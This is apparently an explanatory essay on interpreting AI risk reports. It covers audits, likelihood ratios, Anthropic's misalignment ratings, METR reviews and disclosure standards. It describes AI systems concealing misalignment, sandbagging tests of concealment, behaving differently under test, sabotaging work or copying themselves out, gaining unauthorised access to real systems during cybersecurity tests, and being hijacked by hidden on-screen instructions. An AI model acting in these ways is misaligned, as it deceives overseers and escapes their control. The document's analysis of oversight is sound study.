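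An analyst should change only the input that the new data bears on. If a scenario model was built on 50 criminal groups and police records now list 100 equally active ones, the estimate of expected harm doubles, but the groups' estimated chance of writing working malware stays the same. After the covert persuasion experiment, an analyst should lower the estimated effect of secretly instructing a chatbot but keep the estimate of what an AI model can do in an open debate. When data arrives late, as with the list of exploited flaws, the analyst should make the revision provisional and set a date to check again.

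Safeguards may also explain why little misuse is reported after a model's release. Only one case in Anthropic's September collection of misuse involved Fable or Mythos, the company's most capable models, and it was a case of illicit distillation (using a model's output to train another model without permission). Tighter filters and restricted access could explain this, as could a shorter time on the market or more careful attackers. If the filters are the reason, the lack of other cases supports keeping them and doesn't show that the models would be harmless without them.

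Incidents that do little damage can also justify a higher risk estimate. In August 2026, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (roughly, a model acting on aims its developers didn't intend) from "very low" to "low", although no such catastrophe had happened. The system card for Mythos 5.1 attributes the change to increased uncertainty after incidents involving models' behaviour in cybersecurity evaluations.

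## Arguing from test results that a risk is low

Developers often rate a risk as low because the model failed tests of the abilities it would need to do harm, or because testers looked for harmful behaviour and saw none. The strength of this evidence depends on whether the testers would have found the ability or behaviour if it had been there.

Misalignment is the hardest case, because a misaligned model might hide the evidence. Anthropic has published several long arguments that the risk from misalignment is low, and METR has reviewed them.

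### The argument from inability

The argument from inability is that a model won't cause a harm because it can't carry out some step the harm requires. Its advantage is that nobody needs to know what the model is inclined to do. If a model can't write working malware even when testers train it to, it can't attack a network with malware it wrote itself.

Anthropic relied on this argument in 2025. After it released Claude Opus 4, someone asked a researcher who had audited the model's behaviour how anyone could know that it wasn't faking good behaviour. The researcher answered mainly that the model lacked the ability to fake it, rather than the inclination. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concluded that Anthropic's models posed a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk of actions that contribute substantially to a later catastrophe. The full report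 (Anthropic, 2025) argued partly that the models had no consistent dangerous goals and partly that they couldn't manage complex sabotage.

The February 2026 risk report made a similar argument for Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic claimed that experience with earlier models gave little reason to expect dangerous goals and that an audit had found none. It also made two claims of inability: that the model couldn't have undermined the audit, and that it had limited ability to reason without showing its reasoning or to complete long software tasks.

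A low score never proves that a model lacks an ability, because a score is at best a lower bound on what the model can do. But while models were weak, the argument from low scores to low risk could hold despite large errors in the tests. If a model loses track of a task after an hour, testers can badly underestimate it and still be right that it couldn't sustain months of sabotage against a research programme.

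Models now fail fewer of the tests used to argue that a risk is low. In June 2026, METR ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, hoping to establish quickly what the model could not do (METR, 2026). Mythos 5 solved some that every public model METR had tested had failed, and METR couldn't set an upper limit on its abilities without writing harder tasks. METR still thought the model was probably unable to fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, because it had seen the model misread subtle instructions and choose poor measures of success, and because the results fitted the trend from earlier models. These are sensible reasons, but relying on them takes more judgement than relying on a failed test.

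Anthropic's ratings for automated research show the same change. In February, Anthropic described Opus 4.6 as "far from" able to fully automate research and development in key fields. By August, Anthropic was using CoBench, which tests whether a model can find the root cause of problems that its staff had already solved. *Anthropic Risk Report*, by the blogger thezvi, gives the scores as 50.3% for Mythos 5 and 62.8% for Model 2, a more capable model that Anthropic uses only internally. Anthropic thinks a model that could fully replace its research staff would score about 85%. Two more gains as large as the one between these models would pass that mark, so a claim of inability based on CoBench might not hold for long.

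Longer tasks are also harder to test. A test of whether a model can run a project for a month may take weeks, which leaves time for only a few trials before the next model is released.

### How much a clean audit is worth

If a model might be able to do harm, its developer needs evidence that it wouldn't do so. This evidence usually comes from an audit, in which testers look for hidden problems, such as the model pursuing its own aims.

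Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 5% chance that a new model has such a problem. The audit comes out clean for 95% of models without the problem and 60% of models with it. Out of 1,000 such models, 50 have the problem, and 30 of those pass. About 902 of the other 950 pass too. The chance that a model with a clean audit has the problem is therefore 30 in 932, or 3.2%.

A better audit might miss the problem only 10% of the time. Then five of the 50 pass, and the chance of a hidden problem after a clean result is 5 in 907, or about 0.6%.

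The strength of a piece of evidence is its likelihood ratio, which is how probable the evidence would be if the problem existed, divided by how probable it would be if the problem didn't exist. For a clean result, the weaker audit has a ratio of 0.60 ÷ 0.95, or 0.63, and the better one has a ratio of 0.11. The rule for updating is:

odds of a problem after the audit = odds before × likelihood ratio

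Odds of 1 to 19 equal a probability of 5%. A likelihood ratio near 1 leaves those odds almost unchanged, while a ratio near 0 almost rules the problem out.

| Chance that the audit misses a real problem | Likelihood ratio of a clean result | Chance of a problem afterwards, if 5% before | If 20% before |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 1 | 5% | 20% |
| 60% | 0.63 | 3.2% | 13.6% |
| 10% | 0.11 | 0.6% | 2.6% |
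| 1% | 0.01 | 0.06% | 0.3% |

An audit's result doesn't show how often the audit misses problems. Two system cards could report the same clean findings, but one could be more than five times as reassuring as the other because its audit misses fewer problems.

A critic of Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude 4 asked whether a deceptive, misaligned model would have produced the same findings. If it would, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the findings shouldn't change anyone's mind. One of the card's authors replied that Anthropic had also examined similar past models and early versions of this one, and that a deceptive model would very probably have slipped up at some point. The author didn't claim that this settled the matter, but it is the right kind of answer because it gives a reason to think the miss rate was low.

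The same critic worried that Anthropic ran its tests on many versions of a model during training and released one that passed. This kind of selection can undermine a good audit. Suppose a problem persists through ten versions, and the audit has an independent 10% chance of missing it in each. The chance that at least one version passes is 1 − 0.9^10, or 65%. If the developer released the first version to pass, the chance that it had a hidden problem would be back to about 3%, even though the audit looked like the better one. Anthropic's researchers replied that they hadn't worked this way, and one thought they hadn't trained very hard against the audit.

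### Estimating what an audit misses

Developers can estimate an audit's miss rate by planting problems in a model. Anthropic, for example, has deliberately trained misaligned models and checked whether its methods would expose them. If auditors find nine out of ten planted problems, that is some evidence that they miss about 10% of similar problems. The miss rate may be higher for problems that arise by accident in training, because planted ones may be cruder and so easier to find.

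Known misses also help readers judge how sensitive an assessment is. In its review of Anthropic's sabotage report for Opus 4.6, METR (2026) pointed to some minor misaligned behaviours that Anthropic's alignment assessment hadn't caught, which suggested to METR that others might remain undetected. METR disagreed with Anthropic mainly about the assessment's sensitivity, partly because the model might have recognised the tests.

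Anthropic's search of its own test records shows how a search can miss incidents. In July 2026 the company disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. It found them by scanning about 141,000 transcripts from tests in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the scan missed another set of transcripts with internet access. Staff checked those in August and found a fourth incident, which had happened in January.

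Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. An initial filter flagged 9.2 million with signs of internet access, which Claude reviewed. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as serious. This is much better evidence than the July scan because the search covered far more of the places where an incident could have occurred. Four incidents are too few to estimate the miss rate precisely, though. A search that missed half of all such incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time. All four also came from tests built by the same outside partner, so the search might be worse at finding other kinds of incidents.

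Several clean results together can be stronger evidence than one. METR wrote that it would have been less confident in its conclusion about Opus 4.6 if the public hadn't already been using the model for weeks without major incidents. If those weeks were as informative as the weaker audit in the example, and independent of it, the chance of a hidden problem would fall from 3.2% to about 2.1%. But if a model had passed the audit by behaving well whenever it might be caught, it could get through those weeks in the same way, so the second clean result would provide very little additional evidence.

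### How Anthropic split up the risk

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report is unusually explicit about its assumptions. The misalignment section focuses on Mythos 5 and Model 2, and covers events up to July 15. The company doesn't plan to release Model 2, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

The section concerns a model that uses its access inside an organisation to tamper with systems or decisions in a way that makes a later catastrophe more likely. Anthropic lists eight ways this could happen. For example, a model might hold back effort on safety research, leave weaknesses in code for a future model to exploit, or copy itself to computers outside the company's control.

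Anthropic divides the total expected harm into harm from these eight pathways, harm from pathways it hasn't thought of, and harm from misalignment that somebody engineered on purpose. It argues briefly that the last two are low. It then divides the first by the kind of misalignment behind it, and treats each part as a product:

expected harm = chance that the misalignment occurs × harm it would do if nothing stopped it × share of that harm that safeguards fail to prevent

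"Pervasive" misalignment would appear in a wide range of situations, so tests should have a good chance of catching it. "Context-dependent" misalignment would appear only in particular situations, which the tests might not include. Anthropic's ratings come out roughly as follows:

| Kind of misalignment | Chance that it occurs | Harm if nothing stopped it | Share that safeguards fail to prevent |
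|---|---|---|---|
| Already known | High, since Anthropic has seen examples | Low | Low |
| Unknown, severe and pervasive | Very low | Not rated | Somewhat low |
| Unknown, severe and context-dependent | Low when combined with the harm | Low when combined with the chance | Low |

thezvi calls these divisions accounting identities, which are true by definition and so can't be evidence of anything. That is correct, but they make the argument easier to check. A reader can see that Anthropic doesn't deny that its models are misaligned in some ways. It argues that the known problems aren't of a kind that leads to catastrophe, and that worse ones probably don't exist.

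However, the factors aren't independent. thezvi objects to the claim that safeguards would be somewhat likely to stop harm from unknown pervasive misalignment. If a problem that appears in many situations had escaped every test, the company's understanding of its models would be badly wrong, and the safeguards built on that understanding would be less trustworthy. An analyst who multiplied a small chance of the problem by the safeguards' usual failure rate would underestimate the risk.

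### The claim that carries the most weight

The first of Anthropic's eight claims is that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, the ability to deliberately undermine Anthropic's methods of checking on them. Most of the ratings depend on this claim, although it isn't a factor in the formula. Anthropic often argues "we would have seen this, and we haven't", but the first half could be false if a model had strong covert capabilities. thezvi notes that Anthropic acknowledges many of the other claims would fail if this one did.

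In the audit example, it is a claim about the miss rate. Suppose an audit misses 10% of problems in ordinary models but nearly all problems in a model with strong covert capabilities. If there is a 10% chance that the model has those capabilities, the chance of a hidden problem after a clean audit is 1.0% instead of 0.6%. About half of that 1.0% comes from models that can hide their actions, which are the models a developer would most want to catch.

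Anthropic could once argue that its models were unable to carry out complex sabotage. It now relies heavily on their being unable to conceal sabotage, which is also an argument from inability. The evidence is that the models do badly on tests of the abilities they would need for this. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) listed these abilities as reasoning that doesn't appear in the model's written output, keeping secrets, and acting carefully and decisively.

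This argument is circular, since a model with strong covert capabilities might deliberately do badly on those tests. The circularity doesn't defeat the argument, because the model would have had to acquire the ability to hide before anyone caught it practising, and earlier, weaker versions would have had to avoid revealing it. thezvi has doubts about the evidence but thinks the claim is probably true for now, and expects it to become less true over time. Anthropic's own list of limitations begins with the possibility that its models have stronger covert capabilities than it believes, and also includes the possibility that abilities and tendencies will change suddenly as models grow.

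The claim that unknown pervasive misalignment is very unlikely shows how much else depends on it. Anthropic supports it with four arguments:

- Experience with earlier models suggests that such misalignment is unlikely.
- Experiments in deliberately training misaligned models suggest that it is somewhat unlikely.
- The particular training that these models received is somewhat unlikely to have produced it.
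- The alignment assessment makes it unlikely.

None of the four arguments is enough on its own to support "very unlikely". Together they could be, if they were reasonably independent. But the argument from earlier models assumes that Anthropic would have noticed severe misalignment in those models, and the argument from the assessment assumes the same about the models assessed. If models can hide more than Anthropic thinks, both arguments are weaker.

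Anthropic is less confident about context-dependent misalignment, and with reason, because a problem that appears in one situation in a million would rarely show up in past experience or in an audit. Anthropic again argues partly from what models can't do. A model would have to get many things right to cause a catastrophe by any of the eight pathways, and Anthropic doesn't think current models can.

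### From "very low" to "low"

Anthropic thought its arguments about misalignment probably still supported a risk level of "very low", and described raising the level to "low" after the cybersecurity incidents as a precaution.

thezvi found a problem with the first part of that. Anthropic's eighth claim rates the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment as "low". That risk is one part of the total, and a total can't be smaller than one of its parts. Unless Anthropic was using the word more loosely in the eighth claim, its arguments could never have supported "very low", and the rating that it presented as cautious was the lowest one available.

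The dispute is hard to settle because Anthropic's ratings have no strict definitions, so two people can agree about all the evidence and still choose different ratings. thezvi, who would lean towards "medium", also complains about the lack of definitions. If "very low" meant less than one chance in 10,000 a year and "low" meant less than one in 1,000, a reader could check whether the ratings of the parts were consistent with the overall rating.

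Anthropic also changed a rating after the fact. In February it had rated the risk of its models helping someone make known biological or chemical weapons as "very low but not negligible". According to *Anthropic Risk Report* (Constantin, 2026), the August report raised that rating to "low" after the company discovered that its biological weapons filters hadn't been running on the platforms its contractors used. Anthropic had counted the filters as present there without checking, and nothing suggests that the danger in February was greater than anyone could have known.

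### Why METR agreed with the rating

In METR's October 2026 *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes agreed, as a best guess, that the risk was low. Their main reason was the models' limited capabilities. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk if there had been one.

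That last doubt is about the likelihood ratio. If the methods would have given similar results for a riskier model, the results do little to show that this one is safe, and the argument has to depend on something else. METR's argument depended on what the models couldn't yet do.

Two analysts can agree on the overall risk while disagreeing about the probabilities they multiplied to estimate it. Suppose one puts the chance of hidden, severe misalignment at 1%, and the chance that a model misaligned in that way could cause a catastrophe at 10%. The other puts the first probability at 10% and the second at 1%. (These figures are invented, and neither Anthropic nor METR gave any.) Both estimate the risk at 0.1% and would describe it with the same word. If a more capable model then appears and both raise the second probability to 50%, the first analyst's estimate rises to 0.5% and the other's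 to 5%.

Anthropic's position is more complicated than the first analyst's because it also depends on limited capabilities. But the example shows that how long a rating stays valid depends on the grounds for it. A rating based on good alignment can carry over to the next model if the training is similar, while one based on inability has to be reassessed whenever capabilities improve. A month after METR published its review, Anthropic had released newer versions of Mythos.

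METR described the review as relatively lightweight. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic had the right to veto publication or redact any part, though it redacted nothing. The reviewers therefore agreed with Anthropic's argument as outside readers, without independently measuring the models.

In November METR published a review of another section of the same report, on AI that speeds up AI research. This time it had much more access to Anthropic's data. Anthropic's early warning threshold is crossed when automation doubles the pace of AI progress, and Anthropic judged that its models hadn't crossed it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

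Those two findings are consistent because Anthropic designed the threshold to give warning before the danger arrives. Its main worry is a far larger jump, in which AI improves AI so quickly that a year brings the equivalent of a thousandfold increase in scale or much more. A model can be past the threshold and still well short of that jump. "Below the threshold" and "low risk" are therefore separate claims, and METR had reason to accept one without the other.

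### The 2025 criticism and what has changed

The critic's broader complaint about the Claude 4 system card was that the published tests didn't support the conclusion people would draw from them. After 120 pages of statistics and methods, the best defence the critic could offer for Anthropic's judgement was that the company might have had other, unpublished reasons. One of the authors agreed that the audit wasn't a safety case (a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use). Another said the team had started the work because it worried about missing signs that were easy to catch.

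Anthropic has since published much more of the argument. A reader of the August report can reject a particular claim and see which conclusions depend on it, as thezvi does claim by claim. Having expected stronger arguments, and assuming these were the best Anthropic could find, thezvi became slightly less confident that the risk was low. That is a fair use of the evidence, and it was possible only because Anthropic had written the arguments down.

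Outside review has also become more common. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) was based on redacted and unredacted drafts of Anthropic's report and other material the company supplied. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) presents a pilot assessment of the risk from AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, all of which took part.

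Giving evaluators more access hasn't always let the public see more. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators could state their main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other developers move faster, which is a real harm if faster progress is itself one of the dangers. METR added that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers have to trust METR's judgement on points where other experts might have read the evidence differently.

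Redactions can also change the impression a report gives. Jurkovic and colleagues thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, based on examples that Anthropic left out of the public version of its August report.

Ajeya Cotra worked on METR's investigation of the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), she argues that companies' safety claims are still too general and imprecise to verify or disprove, and that no company's public claims cover all the important questions about losing control of AI. She doubts that checking those claims should be the priority. She would rather companies and outside investigators produced far more concrete evidence and published as much of it as they could, so that other scientists could form their own views and judge how well the investigators had done their work.

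Cotra accepts that some redaction is unavoidable. But some of the most useful figures for judging a clean audit, such as how many planted problems the auditors found and how many real ones were discovered only later, could probably be published without revealing much sensitive information.

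## Writing and reading the claims in a report

Publishing more evidence helps readers only if they can tell which conclusion each piece supports. A developer can show this in a claim table with one row for each important conclusion. Of the three sample rows below, the first two use published results. The claim in the third is made up, because Anthropic's rating of "low" has no number attached. The confidence ratings are also illustrative.

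| Claim | Kind | Evidence | Linking assumptions | Confidence | What would change it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology: mid-2025 models made novices less than five times as likely to complete three core laboratory tasks | Uplift | 4 of 77 people with models succeeded, and 5 of 76 without; 95% interval for the ratio, 0.24 to 2.62 | The participants resemble the novices of concern; a four-hour course taught them to use the models well | High for those models and similar novices; none for newer models | A trial with 2026 models |
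| Cyber: GPT-6.2 Astra can usually take over a small, hardened network that nobody is actively defending | Capability | 12 successes in 12 runs on Zero Energy | Other such networks are no harder; the setup error didn't decide the outcome | Fairly high | Repeated failures on another team's network, without the error |
| Misalignment: the yearly chance that a company's own models help cause a catastrophe by sabotaging its work is below 1 in 1,000 | Risk estimate | Audits found no severe misalignment; the models did badly on tests of concealment | Auditors would have noticed; the models behave in use as they do in tests; the company has thought of every serious pathway | Low | Auditors missing planted problems; a model that conceals well; a serious incident |

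The table labels each claim by kind, so a reader can see that the claim in the cyber row isn't a forecast of attacks. The claim in the misalignment row is the broadest and rests on the most doubtful assumptions. One of them is that models behave the same in use as in tests. This was wrong for all six models that Hsu and Arnesen studied, which did worse in the tests than in use.

The assumptions column follows a proposal by Barnett and Thiergart (2024) in *Declare and Justify*. They argue that regulators should require developers to identify and justify the main assumptions behind their evaluations, for example that the threat models are comprehensive and that testers drew out the model's full ability. They think developers can't yet justify many of these assumptions, and they want AI development to halt if the justification is inadequate or the tests show unacceptable danger. Someone who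 rejects that rule can still use the column, because marking an assumption "unsupported" shows readers where the argument is weak.

Listing the assumptions also shows how much confidence they can support. Suppose a conclusion follows if four assumptions hold, each 90% likely. If they are independent, the chance that all four hold is 0.9^4, or 66%. It would be 90% if they could only fail together, and 60% if no two could fail at once. The conclusion might be true even if an assumption fails, so these figures are minimums for its probability. But a developer with no other argument would have no grounds for stating 95% confidence.

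### What current guidance asks for

The last column of the table resembles a requirement in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a reporting standard by McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025). The standard asks developers to give "falsification" conditions for their conclusions and to state whether they registered those conditions in advance. Developers who write down beforehand what would prove them wrong can't easily reinterpret an unwelcome score later.

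STREAM covers benchmarks of chemical and biological capabilities and draws on consultation with 23 experts in government, companies, universities and civil society. Most of its criteria concern the conditions of a test, but five concern interpretation. Besides giving falsification conditions, the developer should state its overall conclusions about capability or risk and connect them with the evidence, predict how near-future models will perform, describe notable disagreements, and report how long staff had to interpret the results before release. That last item is unusual. It is useful because staff who had only two days would have had little time to read logs or rerun a surprising test.

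STREAM is a reporting standard. McCaslin and colleagues don't use it to judge the evaluations themselves or the risk conclusions that developers draw from them, so a developer could clearly document a poor argument and still meet every criterion.

Government guidance is narrower still. *Best Practice*, a July 2026 guide for outside evaluators, comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union. It builds on NIST AI 800-2, US guidance on automated benchmark tests. *Best Practice* advises evaluators to define what they want to measure before they start, because the definition limits what they can later claim, and to check automated graders against human judgements on a sample of answers. It warns that automating scoring can push evaluators towards measuring whatever a machine can easily score instead of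 what they wanted to know.

The network left interpreting results out of the guide's scope, along with propensity tests, attacks on safeguards and uplift studies. An evaluator who follows the guide will produce a sound score but get no help inferring real-world risk from it.

*What information should AI evaluators share?*, a companion note that Canada's government published for the same AAIMES Network, applies to evaluations of every kind. It calls for evaluators to state the intended context of use, the limits of the results and any conflicts of interest, and to include confidence intervals in almost all evaluations. These requirements help a reader judge how far a result extends, but they don't include an estimate of harm.

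OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) goes further into the step from score to capability. It sorts claims into three types and matches each with a test setup:

- To claim that a model has a capability, evaluators should use the strongest credible harness and a budget that a capable user would have.
- To compare models, they should keep the tasks, scoring and budget fixed, and choose the harness or set of harnesses in advance.
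- To claim that safeguards are robust, they should mount the strongest credible attack for a stated kind of adversary with a stated budget.

OpenAI also asks evaluators to report how checks for cheating, refusals, leaked answers, faulty tasks and sandbagging changed the result. In METR's evaluation of GPT-5.4, for instance, the model seemed able to complete tasks about 13 hours long, but the estimate fell to about six hours once reviewers discounted successes that came from exploiting the test. If scores are still rising when the budget runs out, evaluators should describe the result as a lower bound. They should also consider giving the expected cost of a success, which is the cost per attempt divided by the success rate. A model that succeeds 5% of the time at $20 an attempt costs $400 per success, which an analyst can compare with what a criminal group could spend.

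The playbook does not settle how outsiders should evaluate claims about misalignment and propensity. Anthropic addressed propensity in its November guide to safety evaluations. The guide defines these evaluations as tests of whether a model's response makes harm more or less likely, and how severe that harm would be. The scoring therefore includes severity, which most safety benchmarks leave out. But each judgement covers one response to one input, so a company still needs separate evidence on exposure.

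Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI, starts from the claims instead of the tests. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that outside evaluators with employee-like access try to verify or falsify a developer's safety claims and report publicly on what they find. The proposal covers only the risk of losing control of AI through scheming, in which a model covertly subverts its developers in pursuit of goals they didn't intend. Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) gives four claims that a developer should be able to make with confidence:

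1. Training didn't reward subversion.
2. Strong evaluations and attempts to provoke the model suggest that it has no propensity for subversion.
3. The model never attempted subversion while the company was using it internally.
4. The company would detect subversive reasoning.

The third claim depends on the fourth. If the fourth doesn't hold, the third must be narrowed to "no detected attempts", and the second is weaker too. Even if all four were true, they would support only a claim about one kind of misbehaviour up to now, not an estimate of the probability of a catastrophe.

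### What the rules require

Companies that sign the safety and security chapter of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, commit to estimating the probability and severity of harm for each large-scale risk the chapter covers. The estimate can be a score, a matrix or a probability distribution, and it can be qualitative, so a rating of "moderate" may be enough. According to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, the chapter's third appendix also requires evidence that evaluations have internal and external validity and are reproducible.

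Companies that sign the code must explain to the EU's AI Office why they consider the risks acceptable, and describe foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. This is close to the last column of the claim table, but the public may get only a summary of the explanation. Signing is voluntary, though it is one way for a company to show that it complies with the EU's AI Act, which is binding.

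California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and, when they release a new frontier model, summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. It doesn't prescribe a method for estimating that risk or require developers to give a probability.

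SB 53 also prohibits developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. A company that wrote "the model poses no catastrophic risk" based on a few benchmark scores might therefore have to show that the inference was reasonable, and a claim table written before release would be useful evidence.

### What "High" and "Critical" mean

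Readers can easily mistake a threshold label for a risk estimate. According to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, developers specify in advance which capabilities would pose intolerable risks without sufficient safeguards. They then assess whether a model has any of these capabilities and use the result to help decide what to do next.

OpenAI's version, the Preparedness Framework of April 2025, has two levels. *When an Evaluation Becomes a Claim* (Samadi, 2026) explains that a model with "High" capability needs robust safeguards before release, while one with "Critical" capability needs safeguards even during development. OpenAI decides whether a model has reached a level by judging all the evidence together, including test results. "High" therefore means that OpenAI has decided the model needs the safeguards for that level.

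A "High" capability label doesn't give the probability of harm, and two models with the same label can carry quite different risks. Suppose one developer's filters let through 1% of dangerous requests and another's let through 10%. With the same traffic, the second model would give ten times as many dangerous answers, but both could still be labeled "High". "High" in biology may also mean a different expected harm from "High" in cybersecurity, because each category has its own definition. A model just below a threshold may be nearly as dangerous as one just above it.

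Risk thresholds also change over time. Anthropic put version 3.4 of its Responsible Scaling Policy into force on July 8, 2026, less than five months after version 3.0. By its August risk report, Anthropic had updated its thresholds for automated AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons. "Below the threshold" may therefore refer to different thresholds in two of its reports, so readers need to check the definitions before comparing them.

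### How GPT-4o became "medium" at persuasion

A risk label can leave out much of the detail behind it. In August 2024, OpenAI rated GPT-4o "Medium" for persuasion, but added that the model had "marginally" crossed the threshold from low risk. According to Samadi, the rating came from two sets of experiments, which OpenAI judged against thresholds it had registered in advance.

One set of tests measured persuasion through text. Participants gave their opinions on political topics after reading articles by GPT-4o, chatting with it or reading articles by professional writers. Overall, the AI was no more persuasive than the writers, but it did better in three of 12 comparisons. How impressive that is depends on what counted as doing better. If any lead counted, three is fewer than the roughly six expected if the AI and the writers were equally persuasive. If only statistically significant leads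 counted, three is more than chance would normally produce.

The other set tested voice on more than 3,800 participants. GPT-4o's audio clips had 78% of the effect of clips recorded by people, and its conversations had 65% of the effect of conversations with a person. A week later, almost no effect remained, at 0.8% for the AI conversations and −0.72% for the AI clips. OpenAI rated voice as low risk.

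The "Medium" on the scorecard therefore came from the text results alone, which only narrowly crossed the threshold. The rating didn't mean that GPT-4o was more persuasive than people, and the results don't support that claim. Samadi considers the section relatively strong because a reader can trace how the experiments led to the label. Its weakness is that "Medium" is easier to remember and repeat than the qualifier "marginally".

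The rating also depended on rules that OpenAI later changed. The 2025 framework has thresholds for biology and chemistry, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement, but not for persuasion, so a later model with the same results would get no persuasion label. Since then, AI models have out-argued elite debaters in experiments, so the lack of a label doesn't mean that models have lost the ability.

### Wordings that hide an inference

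Batalis remembers a long argument with her doctoral adviser about whether she could write that protein transport was "inhibited" or only that it had "decreased". "Decreased" describes a measurement, but "inhibited" also implies a cause, as do many words in safety reports.

"Can enable" is one of the most common phrases used to move from what a model can output to what a person can achieve with that output. CSET's *AI Safety Evaluations* treats these as separate questions. The word "can" also doesn't show how often something happens, since it is accurate even for something that happens once in 1,000 attempts.

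The word "poses" makes risk look like a property of the model itself. The claim "The model poses a biological risk" doesn't specify an attacker, safeguards or a likelihood, so it is true of almost any capable model and hard to refute.

Saying that a model "is safe" leaves out the setting and how much risk somebody has decided to accept. Saying that it "is robust" is similarly incomplete. When Google DeepMind tried attacks designed for Gemini 2.0 on Gemini 2.5, the success rate fell from 92% to 18%. As Samadi recounts, the company then designed attacks for Gemini 2.5, and in one setting they succeeded 94.6% of the time. Both results are correct, but the first would have been poor support for calling Gemini 2.5 robust.

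The claim that "safeguards reduce the risk" can hide a mixed result. Anthropic tested whether hidden instructions on a screen could hijack Claude Sonnet 4.6 as it operated a computer. In one mode, safeguards cut the success rate of single attempts from 12.0% to 8.0%. But when the attacker had 200 attempts at each goal, the share of goals with at least one success rose from 42.9% without safeguards to 50.0% with them. Those percentages are consistent with six and seven goals out of 14, which would make the increase a single goal. With so few goals, the 200-attempt result can't show whether the safeguards helped or hurt.

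"Probability of harm" usually means a failure rate in a test, which doesn't account for exposure or for how often a failure injures someone.

The sentences in this table are inventions, but each uses one of these wordings:

| Original | What it takes for granted | Rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| The model can enable novices to make a virus. | Good answers lead to success in a laboratory | The model scored 58% on a virology quiz on which experts averaged 22%. No trial has measured whether novices succeed more often with it. |
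| The model poses a severe cyber risk. | Attackers will get the model, use it and beat real defences | With safeguards off, the model took over an undefended simulated network in 9 of 10 runs. The company expects more attacks on small firms if criminals bypass the safeguards, but hasn't estimated how many. |
| The model is safe to release. | Testers would have seen any danger; the remaining risk is acceptable | Testers saw no sabotage in 2,000 staged scenarios, which gives a 95% upper bound of about 0.15% for scenarios like these. The company accepts the remaining risk while its current monitoring is in place. |
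| The probability of harm is 2%. | Users ask what the testers asked; every bad answer does harm | An AI grader marked 20 of 1,000 test answers as harmful. The company hasn't estimated how often such answers would injure anyone. |

### Too much detail for attackers, or for readers

Developers have good reasons not to publish everything. A set of questions about making weapons may itself be a guide to making them, and an account of a successful jailbreak lets other people repeat it. Published questions can also leak into training data, so the Canadian note recommends keeping a large part of each test set private.

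Most of a claim table is much less sensitive. Knowing that four of 77 novices completed three tasks, for example, would not enable anyone to make a virus. But an attacker could use a precise account of where a model fails to decide which expert to recruit, or a list of weak safeguards to decide what to attack first.

For such details, AAIMES Network suggests different versions for the public, for trusted bodies such as governments, and for the developer, who needs the full list of weaknesses to fix them. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that developers show the withheld material to an independent third party and include that party's statement in the report. The statement's value depends on how independent the third party is and how much of the material it was shown.

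Companies have begun to work this way. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had started giving a METR team employee-like access, and that METR would publish the results of its risk assessments. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months inside OpenAI. OpenAI agreed to let the team publicly explain the conditions and limitations of its work, so readers will at least know what the team couldn't examine.

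Anthropic withholds commercially sensitive information, such as details of its computing power and training, as well as information that could be misused. Commercial secrecy may be legitimate, but readers should judge it differently from secrecy meant to prevent misuse, so they should know which reason applies. SB 53 lets developers redact their published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, and requires them to describe the nature of each redaction and justify it as far as those concerns allow.

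The opposite complaint is that a report full of qualifications is useless to anyone who has to make a decision. All four rewrites in the table are longer than the originals, and a minister or a hospital's head of security won't read 200 pages of them. Some qualifications are also close to worthless. For example, "Results may not generalise" is true of every test, so it can't help anyone decide what to do.

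Specific qualifications are more useful than general ones. A head of security who reads "nobody was defending the network" can see that the result is most relevant at night and at weekends, when no one is watching the alarms. A summary can give the conclusion first, then the one or two assumptions that would reverse the decision if they were false, and leave the rest to the claim table. Sometimes no assumption would reverse the decision. If a company would add the same safeguards whether it thought a model was 30% or 90% likely to give novices serious help, the writer doesn't need to settle which figure is right in the summary.

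Samadi accepts that a public document has to summarize the evidence, but a reader who doubts the conclusion should still be able to trace it back to the result.

### Reading a report

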